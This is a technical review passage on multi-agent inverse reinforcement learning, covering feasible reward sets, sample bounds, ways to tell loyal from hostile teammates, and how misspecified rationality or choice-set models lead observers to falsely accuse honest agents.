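*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) examines the feasible set with a stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can each hunt a hare instead. If the observer sees only joint stag hunts, the set contains every reward under which neither hunter would gain by switching to hare alone. These rewards can describe quite different games. Under some, hunting stag is best whatever the partner does, so hunting hare together is no longer an equilibrium. Under others, one hunter hunting stag while the other hunts hare becomes an equilibrium.

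All of a single agent's optimal policies have the same value, but different equilibria of a game can have different values. A reward that fits the observed equilibrium may therefore predict the wrong behaviour elsewhere. Freihaut and Ramponi first consider requiring the reward to fit every equilibrium of the true game. This would make the set of possible rewards more informative, but in general even one Nash equilibrium is too hard to compute, and the observer has usually seen only one.

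Their practical solution is entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for unpredictability to each member's reward. The best policy then follows the Boltzmann formula, and the equilibrium is a quantal response equilibrium. Every action has a nonzero probability, so the observer also learns from the less common ones. A constant reward would make A equally likely to choose either door, so a worker who uses the wide door 85% of the time can't have a constant reward.

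In the stag-hunt example, two hunters get 3 each if they both hunt stag, 1 each if they both hunt hare, and nothing if they choose differently. One hunter has a rationality parameter of 0.5 and hunts stag 78% of the time, while the other has a parameter of 1 and hunts stag 89% of the time. An observer who knows these parameters and frequencies, and knows that the payoffs are symmetric, can solve two equations to find that stag is worth about 3 more than hare if the partner hunts stag, and about 1 less if the partner hunts hare. These differences rule out the distorted games above. But the observer can't recover all four payoffs, because the equations contain only differences. If both hunters had the same rationality parameter, the two equations would be identical and even the differences would remain uncertain.

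Freihaut and Ramponi present a unique equilibrium as the main benefit of regularisation. The noise makes each member respond gradually to the others, and with enough of it, only one combination of policies is an equilibrium. With less noise, there can be several. In the door game with β = 2, the equilibrium at 80% is the only one. With β = 8, there are three, in which two loyal workers use the wide door about 2%, 24% or 99.97% of the time. The equations for the reward hold in all three, but the observer can't predict from the reward alone which one the workers will settle into.

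### How much data the set requires

Freihaut and Ramponi also derive bounds on the number of samples that are enough to estimate the feasible set. For two members in a quantal response equilibrium, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the bound is:

N = γ² · R² · S · |A| · |B| / ((1 − γ)⁴ · ε² · Δ⁴)

- S is the number of states, and |A| and |B| are the numbers of actions available to the two members. With more members, the bound multiplies by the number of actions of each, so it grows exponentially with the size of the team.
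- R is the largest possible reward.
- γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound about 12,000 times as large, because errors about each step then accumulate over a much longer future.
- ε is the permitted error, the most that any member could gain by departing from the behaviour that the recovered reward predicts. Halving it quadruples the bound.
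- Δ is the smallest probability that either member gives to any action. Halving it multiplies the bound by 16, because the method uses logarithms and reciprocals of these probabilities, which are hard to estimate when an action is rare.

Their bound for a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises is the same formula without Δ. For a task with 100 states and two actions each, with γ = 0.9, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, that bound is about 324 million samples. With Δ = 0.12, the bound for quantal response equilibrium is about 1.6 trillion. These are upper bounds, so fewer samples may be enough. But both assume the observer can try any combination of actions in any situation as often as it likes, which somebody watching a real team can't do.

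Barbara and colleagues show from the other direction why rare actions cause so much trouble. Suppose A always uses the wide door. In an exact Nash equilibrium, the narrow door may then be worth much less to A. If A uses the narrow door once in a million trips, however, the two doors must be worth exactly the same to it, since otherwise A would never use the worse one. No realistic record can distinguish these cases, yet the feasible sets are far apart. If the observer knows that A takes each action either never or at least a fraction π of the time, the problem becomes solvable. But any method that is correct with probability 1 − δ needs a number of observations at least proportional to:

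ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − π)) + (n + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

where n is the number of actions and ε is now the permitted error in the payoffs. The first part is the time it takes to be fairly sure of seeing every action that A uses. With π = 1% and δ = 1%, that is about 460 observations. The second is the cost of estimating the probabilities accurately.

### Methods of estimation

If the members are in a quantal response equilibrium, the observer can often estimate the reward with ordinary regression. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a method. The observer first estimates how often each player takes each action. The logarithm of the ratio between two of a player's action frequencies, divided by the rationality parameter, equals the average difference in value between the two actions. This gives linear equations, which the observer then solves by least squares.

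For one-shot games, the method requires only a sample of joint actions, the rationality parameter and a list of features that determine the payoffs. Two players with ten actions each provide 18 equations for 100 payoffs, so the answer is unique only if the payoffs depend on at most 18 features and the equations are sufficiently different. Liao and colleagues also assume that one player's gain is the other's loss, which in a team would mean assuming hostility before the analysis began.

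*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) removes the need to know the rationality parameter β in advance. Doubling every reward has the same effect on behaviour as doubling β, so the method fixes the overall scale of the rewards and estimates β together with them. In games with several states, its error falls as the inverse square root of the number of observations if the observer knows how actions change the state.

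For longer tasks, *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends AIRL, the method that GRAIL uses to learn a reward from recordings. The extended method, MA-AIRL, assumes that members take turns responding to the others' current actions, each following a Boltzmann rule, until the pattern of play is stable. It alternates between adjusting the members' rewards and retraining their policies. It needs recordings of the whole team and an environment or simulator in which to run the new policies. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that MA-AIRL outperformed pure imitation in navigation, communication and keep-away tasks.

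A simulator is often unavailable, for example when the agents are animals. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, use only recorded trajectories. Their method first predicts, for each action an agent could take, the discounted total of each feature that would follow if the others behaved as they do in the recordings. It then looks for feature weights that score the action taken above randomly drawn alternatives. A second condition keeps the predictions for neighbouring steps consistent. In animals searching for food together, the method found different rewards for leaders and followers, both in where they preferred to be and in how they responded to each other. Zhang and colleagues claim only that these rewards are compatible with the behaviour, not that they are the true ones.

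### Recovering only the sign

An observer who wants to know whether a teammate is loyal doesn't need the whole reward. It needs only to know whether team success counts positively or negatively for the teammate. Suppose A's reward has two parts:

A's reward = c · (1 if A uses the wide door, otherwise 0) + w · (team reward)

Here c is A's own preference for the wide door, perhaps because it is nearer, and w is the weight on team success. If B uses the wide door a fraction q of the time, the team gains 1.5q − 0.5 on average when A uses the wide door instead of the narrow one. Under the Boltzmann model:

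log-odds that A uses the wide door = β · (c + w · (1.5q − 0.5))

Suppose β = 2 and B uses the wide door 90% of the time. A uses it 85% of the time, which gives log-odds of 1.7 and an advantage of 0.85 for the wide door. A loyal worker (c = 0, w = 1), a selfish one (c = 0.85, w = 0) and a hostile one with a strong liking for the wide door (c = 1.7, w = −1) would all use it this often, so an observer can't tell them apart however long it watches A and B.

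The observer can determine the sign of w if it can bound c by other means. If both doors are about equally convenient, so that c is between -0.3 and 0.3, w must be between 0.65 and 1.35. More generally, a teammate that loses more by helping the team than it could plausibly gain privately must have a positive weight, and one that loses that much by harming the team must have a negative weight.

A second partner can settle the question when c is unknown. If worker C uses the wide door only 20% of the time, the team now loses 0.2 on average when A chooses the wide door. The team could also give A a day of small parcels to carry alone, so that its choice of door affects nobody else. The table shows how often A would use the wide door in each case.

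| A's attitude | With B | With C | Alone with parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 85% | 40% | 50% |
| Selfish | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Hostile | 85% | 98% | 97% |

The loyal worker moves toward its partner's choice, while the hostile one moves away from it. The observer can find the sign of w just by checking whether A uses the wide door more often with the partner who uses it more. The value of β doesn't matter as long as it is the same with both partners.

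If A is hostile and the observer starts at even odds, the observer needs about six trips with C to distinguish A from a loyal worker at a threshold of 4.6, but about 46 to distinguish A from a selfish one. The observer learns nothing from changing partners if every partner uses the wide door equally often. The parcels help only if A likes the wide door as much with a parcel as with a crate.

### General results on partners and environments

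Research on single agents had already shown that changing the environment helps an observer recover the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proved that an observer who can freely choose how actions change the situation can recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible, and that the number of experiments required grows only logarithmically. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) showed that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if they differ in the right way. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expressed this requirement as a condition on the rank of a matrix, which an observer can check.

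Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply the same idea to teams, where a new partner changes what an agent's actions lead to. In their model, each agent i in a group of n has the reward:

R_i = r_i + (λ_i / (n − 1)) · (sum of the others' r)

where r_i is what the agent wants for itself and λ_i (lambda) is the weight it puts on what the others want for themselves, much as in the help-or-hinder model. If those others are pursuing the team objective, λ plays the same role as w.

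Even if the observer knows every λ, watching a single group cannot distinguish private rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping. If the observer sees each agent in two sufficiently different groups, it can determine every λ exactly and every private reward up to a constant. This is because a change in λ would have a different effect in each group, so no single change in the agent's private reward could offset it in both. Three groups can be enough if there is one more agent than the game needs. In a two-player game with agents A, B and C, the groups could be A with B, B with C, and A with C. The proof assumes that the observer knows each agent's policy exactly.

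### What the experiments recovered

For real records, Villin and Dimitrakakis propose two Bayesian methods, which both need a model of how actions change the state. The direct method computes the quantal response equilibrium that each candidate set of rewards and weights would produce in each group, then multiplies the probabilities of the observed actions. Solving a game for every candidate takes a lot of computation. The policy-based method avoids this by estimating the agents' policies from the record, then scoring each candidate reward by how closely those policies match Boltzmann responses to one another.

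The experiments tested the methods on random three-player games with 512 states and five actions, using 200 trajectories of 1,000 steps each. The players came from a pool of four agents, which allows four different groups of three. The true weights lay between −5 and 5. The table gives the mean squared error in λ, scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
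| Policy-based, compared with Boltzmann responses | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policy-based, compared with best responses | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | not tested | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL | not tested | 3.313 |

MAMQL is an earlier method that averages over the other agents' actions. It did little better than guessing, and MA-AIRL did much worse, although Villin and Dimitrakakis had adapted both to the altruism model and given them the true β. Spreading the same number of trajectories over four groups cut the best method's error to about a fifteenth. The direct method did well even with one group, but was less reliable in four-player games. The theory doesn't guarantee good results from one group.

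If random guessing means drawing a weight uniformly from the same range, the best method's typical error was about 0.6. If its errors were normally distributed, it would get the sign wrong for about one agent in 20 given four groups, and one in five given a single group. Most of these mistakes would involve agents that care little about the others either way.

A second experiment tested weak hostility in a simulated kitchen, where two of three chefs worked each shift and could pass each other ingredients or block the cooking pot. All the chefs had weights between −0.25 and 0. After 1,000 trajectories, the scaled error was 0.008 with all three pairings and 0.076 with only one. Under the same interpretation of random guessing, 0.008 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.26, as large as the whole range of the chefs' true weights. An observer could rule out strong hostility towards a colleague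 but could not reliably distinguish mild hostility from indifference.

Separating private rewards from attitudes also matters for anyone who uses the inferred rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis trained an AI chef to give a chosen weight to its partner's inferred reward. When that reward came from the policy-based method with all three pairings, increasing the weight made the partner better off. When it came from MAMQL, increasing the weight didn't help and in some cases left the partner worse off, because the AI was trying to help with something its partner didn't want.

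The model assumes that the agents know one another's private rewards. *DIML* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues that uses theory-of-mind reasoning to relax a similar assumption. An observer can avoid the calculation by measuring effects directly. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), an agent rates another's friendliness by comparing the value of what the other did with the average value of what it might have done instead. This method is quick and can give a negative rating, but it would also rate a loyal forklift driver who drops pallets as unfriendly.

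Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that an agent gives the same weight to everyone, but a saboteur may help some colleagues and hinder others. Suppose A has no preference between the doors, cooperates with B (w = 1) and works against C (w = −1). A uses the wide door 85% of the time with B and 60% with C. An observer who assumes a single weight would calculate w = 0.62 and conclude that A is fairly loyal. The observer could discover the error on the day with the parcels, when A would use the wide door for half of them instead of the 66% expected from that weight.

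## When a wrong model of rationality makes an honest teammate look hostile

In the door example, the observer could tell a loyal worker from a hostile one by watching whether it moved towards its partner's choice of door or away from it. This worked for any positive value of the rationality parameter β. An agent with a negative β tends to choose the actions it values less. A hostile worker with β = −2 and no preference of its own between the doors therefore tends to choose the actions that help the team, and it uses the wide door exactly as often as a loyal one with β = 2, whoever its partner is.

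Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this difficulty is general. They describe an agent by its reward R and its planner p. The planner is whatever turns the reward into a policy, so it includes the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then:

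(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

Any behaviour that can be explained by one aim can also be explained by the opposite aim, pursued in exactly the wrong way. A worker who clears 88% of aisles may want them clear, or may want them blocked but consistently choose the wrong actions. Other explanations fit any behaviour. The agent may have no aims and follow a fixed routine, or it may get a reward of 1 for each action it takes and 0 for any other.

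New partners and environments don't help the observer here, because an explanation and its mirror image predict the same actions in every situation.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Turning an explanation into its mirror image takes only two minus signs, so the two programs are about equally long in any reasonable programming language. The fixed routine is among the simplest explanations. A realistic account of a person is probably much longer, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of participants' social security numbers affected how much the participants would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue this part qualitatively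 and present it as a conjecture.

The online post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that an observer who only wants to predict behaviour can use either of two such explanations. The choice matters to a team that plans to change the worker's behaviour. If a worker with a β of −2 and the opposite goals to a loyal worker were trained until its β rose to 2, it would stop behaving like the loyal worker and start blocking aisles.

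### Assuming a little competence

A saboteur who reliably fails is implausible, and an observer can rule one out by assuming that agents choose what they value more often than what they don't, which excludes negative values of β. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because it cannot come from observation alone, and they hope that a few such assumptions will be enough to infer the rest from data. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about one another's motives. But people don't share all of them. In a study by Miller that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

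In the aisle example, the assumption works as its defenders claim, because a teammate that clears more than half of all aisles in the long run is cooperative whatever the value of β, as long as it is positive. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves a general version for an observer who uses the Boltzmann model and knows the agent's whole policy. If the agent takes every action at least sometimes but takes the best ones most often, the observer will infer a reward that has the same best policies as the true one, even if the agent isn't Boltzmann-rational. If the only error is in β, the inferred reward also ranks all other policies correctly.

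Suppose an honest teammate has β = 0.2 and the observer assumes β = 2. The teammate clears 55% of aisles, so the observer infers that it values clearing only 0.1 more than blocking, when the true difference is 1. The observer still concludes that the teammate is on the team's side, but only weakly.

This protection has two gaps. An observer who must judge quickly doesn't know the whole policy, and an honest teammate may take the wrong action more often than the right one.

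### The clumsy teammate and the misinformed one

An observer who assumes β = 2 and uses Wald's test with 1% error rates stops as soon as blocks lead clearings by three, or clearings lead blocks by three. If an honest teammate's true parameter is β, the probability that it reaches a lead of k blocks first is:

false-attribution rate = 1 / (1 + exp(β · k))

With k = 3, this rate is 0.25% when β = 2 and 35% when β = 0.2. The table gives the rate for several honest teammates when the observer assumes β = 2.

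| Honest teammate | Aisles it blocks | False attributions, lead of 3 | False attributions, lead of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2, as assumed | 12% | 0.25% | 0.0006% |
| β = 1 | 27% | 4.7% | 0.25% |
| β = 0.5 | 38% | 18% | 4.7% |
| β = 0.2 | 45% | 35% | 23% |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| β = 2, but believes blocking helps | 88% | 99.75% | over 99.99% |

The observer reaches a verdict on the clumsy teammate, with β = 0.2, after about nine steps on average. An observer who correctly assumed β = 0.2 would wait for a lead of 23 and accuse this teammate 1% of the time. Requiring a lead of six while assuming β = 2 protects teammates who are a little careless but barely helps the clumsy one. The observer would believe the risk of error was about six in a million when it was 23%.

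A few clumsy members can account for most of the false attributions in a team. Suppose 50 of 1,000 honest members have β = 0.2 and the rest have β = 2. With a lead of three, the observer wrongly accuses about 18 of the 50 and only two of the other 950. Some clumsiness in artificial teammates may be deliberate. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) point out in *(Ir)rationality in AI* that programs trained by reinforcement learning take random actions to explore.

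With more data, an observer would nearly always recognise that the clumsy teammate is honest, because fewer than one in 1,000 such teammates would block half or more of 1,000 aisles.

More data makes the observer more confident that the teammate in the last row is hostile, even though it is trying to help. Suppose a supervisor has told it that crates in the aisles keep forklifts off a wet floor, when the floor is dry. It chooses reliably, so it blocks 88% of aisles, as a saboteur would. If the observer starts by giving hostility a probability of 1%, the average evidence raises this to about 95% after five steps and 99.998% after ten, so a higher threshold would only delay the accusation.

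This teammate behaves like a loyal agent with a negative β. By ruling out negative values, the observer excluded both saboteurs and loyal workers who always fail. Such a saboteur is hard to imagine, but a single piece of bad information can make a loyal worker fail every time. To allow for such workers, the observer has to treat the teammate's beliefs as a separate unknown, as it did with the pallet and the change of aisles.

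### Short-sighted teammates

A teammate can know all the facts and still make systematic mistakes. Suppose clearing an aisle costs the team 0.5 now, in time, and saves it 1.5 later, when others need to pass. The total is 1, as before. If a loyal worker multiplies later benefits by g, it values clearing at:

−0.5 + 1.5 · g

At g = 1, the worker values clearing an aisle at its true value. At g = 1/3, it values clearing at zero, so it chooses at random. A worker who ignores the future (g = 0) values clearing at −0.5 and, with β = 2, blocks 73% of aisles. An observer who assumes that everyone plans ahead will accuse this worker of hostility 95% of the time.

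*Human irrationality* tested how much such mistakes mislead an observer. The researchers simulated biased agents by changing one part of a rational planner's calculation. Short-sighted agents gave too little weight to the future or looked only a few steps ahead. Optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and agents with an illusion of control treated random events as more predictable than they were. In 20 small random environments, the observer used Bayes' rule to choose among 64 possible rewards after watching up to 30 steps.

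When an agent had a systematic bias, an observer that assumed Boltzmann rationality sometimes ended up giving the true reward a lower probability than before it watched the agent. In one example, an agent on a grid went to a nearby reward because a second reward was too far away for it to consider. The observer inferred that the distant reward was worth little more than the near one.

In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias did much better, even when it assumed the wrong strength. An observer who assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness, such as steep discounting of the future when the agent really planned a fixed number of steps ahead, still did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality.

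An agent's biases can help an observer infer what it wants, if the observer models them correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver that planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all of them, so watching it provided only 0.004 nats of information about its reward, out of a possible 1.39. A driver that planned three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if its reward put enough weight on speed, and watching it provided 0.696 nats.

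### When small errors in the model stay small

No observer has a perfect model of its teammates, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that even a nearly correct model may not give a nearly correct answer. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. However small the observer's error about the agent's discount factor or the effects of its actions, for some rewards the inferred reward will be about 0.5 or more from the true one. They describe rewards this far apart as nearly unrelated. Small errors about the policy itself can lead to a distance close to 1.

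The aisle example illustrates the result about policies. With β = 2, a teammate that values clearing an aisle 0.01 more than blocking it clears 50.5% of aisles, and one that values clearing 0.01 less than blocking clears 49.5%. Their aims are opposed, but an observer with a tiny error in its model can mistake one for the other.

The result about discounting depends on rewards that cancel out. In the earlier example, a worker receives a bonus on entering the storeroom and loses it, adjusted for discounting, on leaving. Suppose the bonus is 1,000, the worker leaves one step later, and its discount factor is 0.95. The loss is then 1,000 / 0.95, or about 1,053, and the worker is indifferent to visiting the storeroom. An observer who knows about the bonus but assumes a discount factor of 0.94 will infer from this indifference a loss of 1,000 / 0.94, or about 1,064. With that loss and the worker's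 real discount factor, each visit would lower the total discounted reward by about 11, far more than an aisle is worth. If the bonus were 5, the same error would lower it by only about 0.05. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding some rewards from consideration may avoid such cases, but the observer then has to be sure that it hasn't excluded the true one.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also find that the worst case is bad. In any task with a continuous range of actions, they can construct an agent that is as close as they like to the observer's model and still leads the observer to a very wrong reward. The construction changes the agent's behaviour only at the exact actions the observer happened to record. They consider this unlikely in practice and prove a more encouraging result for agents that meet certain conditions:

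average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) · D

The reward here is a list of numbers, such as the weight on team success, and the error is the distance between the inferred numbers and the true ones. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the agent's real behaviour from the observer's model of it, averaged over the situations the agent meets. The guarantee improves in proportion as the model becomes more accurate.

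The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which must hold for both the real behaviour and the model. Roughly, it means an action that loses appeal as a reward rises can't regain it as the reward rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate becomes more rewarding. A small c means behaviour responds only weakly to the reward. The theorem also requires that only one set of reward numbers fits the agent's behaviour best.

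These results are compatible. Requiring a unique reward excludes the storeroom bonus, where many combinations of bonus and loss fit equally well. Requiring a fixed c rules out cases where very different rewards produce nearly identical behaviour. The two papers also measure error differently. Weights of 0.01 and −0.01 on team success are numerically close, but they rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues' measure for this reason, and argue that most real problems have no unique best-fitting reward.

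Which measure suits a team depends on how much its members care. The observer wants to know the sign of a teammate's weight w on team success, and it gets the sign wrong only if its estimate is off by at least the size of w. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be far above its average:

false-attribution rate ≤ average squared error / w²

If the average squared error is 0.05, the observer accuses at most 5% of fully loyal teammates (w = 1). For teammates with w = 0.2, the formula gives an upper limit of 125%, which guarantees nothing because the rate can never exceed 100%. A proof that the reward error is small therefore gives half-hearted members a weaker guarantee against false accusation than committed ones.

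The theorem may not help clumsy teammates either, because its upper limit on the squared error can be too high to be useful even when its conditions hold. For the teammate with β = 0.2 and an observer who assumes β = 2, D is 0.34. If w can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, c is at most 0.0099, so the upper limit is at least 68, although the largest possible squared error is 4. With unlimited data, the observer would estimate w at 0.1 instead of 1, a squared error of 0.81.

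The limit is also loose for short-sightedness. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 for the agent and 0.95 for the model, Hong and colleagues' formula guarantees only that D is at most 40. In the aisle example, even a loyal and a hostile teammate are only 1.52 apart.

In practice, errors were smaller than these limits suggest. On small grids, Hong and colleagues tested agents that underestimated the risk of slipping or gave too little weight to the future. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the agents differed more from the observer's model. They found the same in a game where a pilot lands a spacecraft and the observer infers where the landing pad is. Some of the simulated pilots misjudged the engine's power, and others were still learning.

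They also recorded ten people playing the game. Many failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then gave the observer a series of models ranging from near-perfect play to the imitation. The closer the model was to the way people played, the better the observer located the pad. This is encouraging, but the last model in the series was the imitation itself. An observer of a real team would have to build its model without being able to check it this way.

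### Options the teammate didn't have

An observer may also be wrong about what else a teammate could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, illustrate this with a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. A robot infers that the shopper likes to pay more for fewer peanuts, but the shopper hadn't noticed the cheaper packet.

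Suppose a worker with a broken trolley has a crate to put down. It can leave the crate in an aisle, worth 0 to the team, or in front of the loading door, worth −1. With a working trolley, it could have taken the crate to the storeroom, worth 1. The worker leaves the crate in the aisle. With β = 2, the observer's conclusion depends on which options it thinks the worker had.

| Options the observer considers | Probability if loyal | Probability if hostile | Change in log-odds of hostility |
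|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle or loading door (correct) | 0.88 | 0.12 | −2 |
| Storeroom, aisle or loading door | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Storeroom or aisle | 0.12 | 0.88 | +2 |

An observer who knows that the trolley is broken takes the choice as strong evidence of loyalty. An observer who thinks that all three options were open learns nothing from it. An observer who overlooks both the broken trolley and the loading door takes it as equally strong evidence of hostility, because the worker seems to have chosen the worst thing it could do.

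Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. A simulated person demonstrated a route across a grid containing lava, and a robot inferred how much the person minded lava and long routes. The table shows the robot's regret, which is how much worse it then performed than a robot that knew the person's real options.

| Who had the best route on their list | Robot's list of routes | Mean regret |
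|---|---|---|
| Person and robot | Shorter than the person's | 0.04 |
| Person and robot | Longer than the person's | −0.04 |
| Person and robot | Partly different | −0.001 |
| Robot only | Longer than the person's | 0.228 |
| Robot only | Partly different | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7. In one case, the person could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. All the other routes on the robot's list were shorter and had less lava, so the robot concluded that the person preferred lava and longer routes.

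Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err on the side of assuming too many options. In the crate example, if the list of options wrongly includes the storeroom, adding the loading door removes the evidence of hostility. But adding the storeroom to a correct list also removes evidence of loyalty, so checking the trolley is better. By checking, the observer also learns whether a saboteur is using a broken trolley as an excuse.

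None of these experiments included a hostile agent or counted how often the observer wrongly judged an honest agent hostile. Hong and colleagues measured errors in the reward, and Freedman and colleagues measured the robot's regret and confidence. The main experiments in *Human irrationality* come closest to measuring such mistakes, because they measured how much probability the observer gave to the true reward. The rates of 35%, 95% and 99.75% given earlier come from calculations for a simple example, and the rates in a real team could be very different.

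### Estimating rationality along with the objective

An observer who doesn't know β can infer it together with the objective. Suppose it considers β = 2 and β = 0.2 equally likely, for loyal and hostile teammates alike. The odds after n blocks in a row then change by a factor of:

(0.88ⁿ + 0.55ⁿ) / (0.12ⁿ + 0.45ⁿ)

Three blocks in a row multiply the odds of hostility by about 9, compared with about 400 for an observer who is sure that β = 2. If the observer waits until the factor reaches 99, it needs seven blocks in a row instead of three, but it accuses at most 2% of honest teammates with β = 0.2, down from 35%. By Ville's inequality, the share of honest teammates it accuses, averaged over the two values of β, is at most 1 in 99, so the share for either value is at most 2 in 99.

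If the observer considers only positive values of β, however many, the misinformed teammate who blocks 88% of aisles still looks hostile. Giving equal weight to negative values would stop the observer from ever deciding whether a teammate is loyal or hostile, because each loyal explanation would then have an equally likely hostile counterpart.

Masters and Sardina proposed a rationality measure for goal recognition, which estimates how wasteful an agent's behaviour has been even under the goal that explains it best. The more wasteful the behaviour looks, the more evenly the observer spreads its probabilities over the goals. This protects a teammate from suspicion if it wanders around the warehouse floor and ends up near the fuse box, but not if it walks straight there because someone gave it the wrong directions to the packing station, since its route is then efficient.

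Models of bounded planning also describe the mistakes themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Evans and colleagues, who infer an agent's preferences together with its short-sightedness, and Hula and colleagues, who infer how far ahead an opponent plans and how impulsive it is. Hong and colleagues report that Reddy and colleagues inferred rewards more accurately by also learning an agent's false beliefs about the effects of its actions. Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases of any kind from demonstrations on similar tasks, but concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

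In the aisle example, an observer who allows for short-sightedness avoids a quick accusation but takes longer to reach an answer. A loyal worker who ignores the future blocks 73% of aisles, and a hostile one who plans ahead blocks 88%. The evidence per step from the hostile worker is only 0.067, so telling them apart takes about 70 steps instead of four. The observer can save time by finding an aisle where a block would hurt the team immediately, because the short-sighted loyal worker will usually clear it and the hostile one will usually leave it blocked.

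### Learning from members known to be honest

A team can also measure how honest people behave. If it is sure of some members' loyalty, it knows their reward and can use their actions to estimate the planner. In the aisle example:

β ≈ ln(clearings / blocks)

If trusted members clear 176 of 200 aisles, the estimate is 1.99, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 2.4. If they clear only 110, the estimate is 0.20 and the interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.5, so the observer can't be sure they do better than chance. Halving the interval takes four times as many aisles. The observer can also detect shared mistakes. If trusted members block aisles because they too believe the floor is wet, the observer will see that blocking is not a sign of disloyalty.

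Using one average β for the whole team can leave its clumsiest members exposed to false accusations. Suppose 5% of trusted members have β = 0.2 and the rest have β = 2. Together they block 13.6% of aisles, which gives an estimate of 1.85. At that value the observer still stops at a lead of three, so it accuses the clumsy members 35% of the time. It should record how much members differ and, if possible, estimate β separately for each person from work that loyal workers and saboteurs both want to do correctly. For example, it could have the suspect sort its own parcels for a day.

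This estimate carries over only if the worker is as reliable with aisles as with parcels. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi warn that poor performance on a badly chosen test can look like a lack of ability. They also note that existing methods for modelling an opponent often require prior knowledge of the agent. With trusted members, that knowledge is that they are loyal, and the team can't have learned this from their behaviour without already assuming something about their competence.

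## When the adversary's objective is not among the hypotheses

An observer can learn from trusted colleagues how reliable honest people are at their work, but not what a saboteur might want. Bayes' rule ranks only the objectives in the hypothesis set, so if the teammate's real objective is missing, the result won't show that all the listed ones are wrong. Ruling out every hostile objective in the set therefore doesn't establish that the teammate is loyal. As *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) points out, rejecting every other hypothesis proves the last one only if we know that the model is correct.

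Much of the research on goal recognition assumes that the true goal is among the hypotheses. Pereira and colleagues define the set of possible goals to include the correct hidden goal, and *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) acknowledges that its own definition, which follows Ramírez and Geffner, makes this assumption. Pereira's thesis allows the observer's description of the environment to be incomplete or approximate, but still starts from a given list of goals.

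### Belief settles on the nearest hypothesis

More data doesn't correct a list of hypotheses that omits the adversary's objective. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions belief ends up confined to the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the agent's real behaviour.

The reason is visible in the running sum of log-likelihood ratios. Let p be the teammate's real action probabilities, h the probabilities under the hostile hypothesis and c those under the cooperative one. The average change in the sum per step is:

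Σ p(a) · ln(h(a) / c(a)) = KL(p, c) − KL(p, h)

If the hostile hypothesis is nearer to the truth, the average is positive and the sum rises without limit, even if both hypotheses are far from the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* shows that belief also concentrates near the available point closest to the truth when the model has infinitely many dimensions.

Settling on the nearest hypothesis can take much longer when the true one is not on the list. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers an observer who thinks an event happens either 20% or 80% of the time. If the true rate is 80%, the chance that 20% fits better after 50 observations is about 2 in 100,000. If the true rate is 60%, 80% is still the nearest hypothesis, but the chance that 20% fits better rises to about 1 in 10.

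### The free-rider

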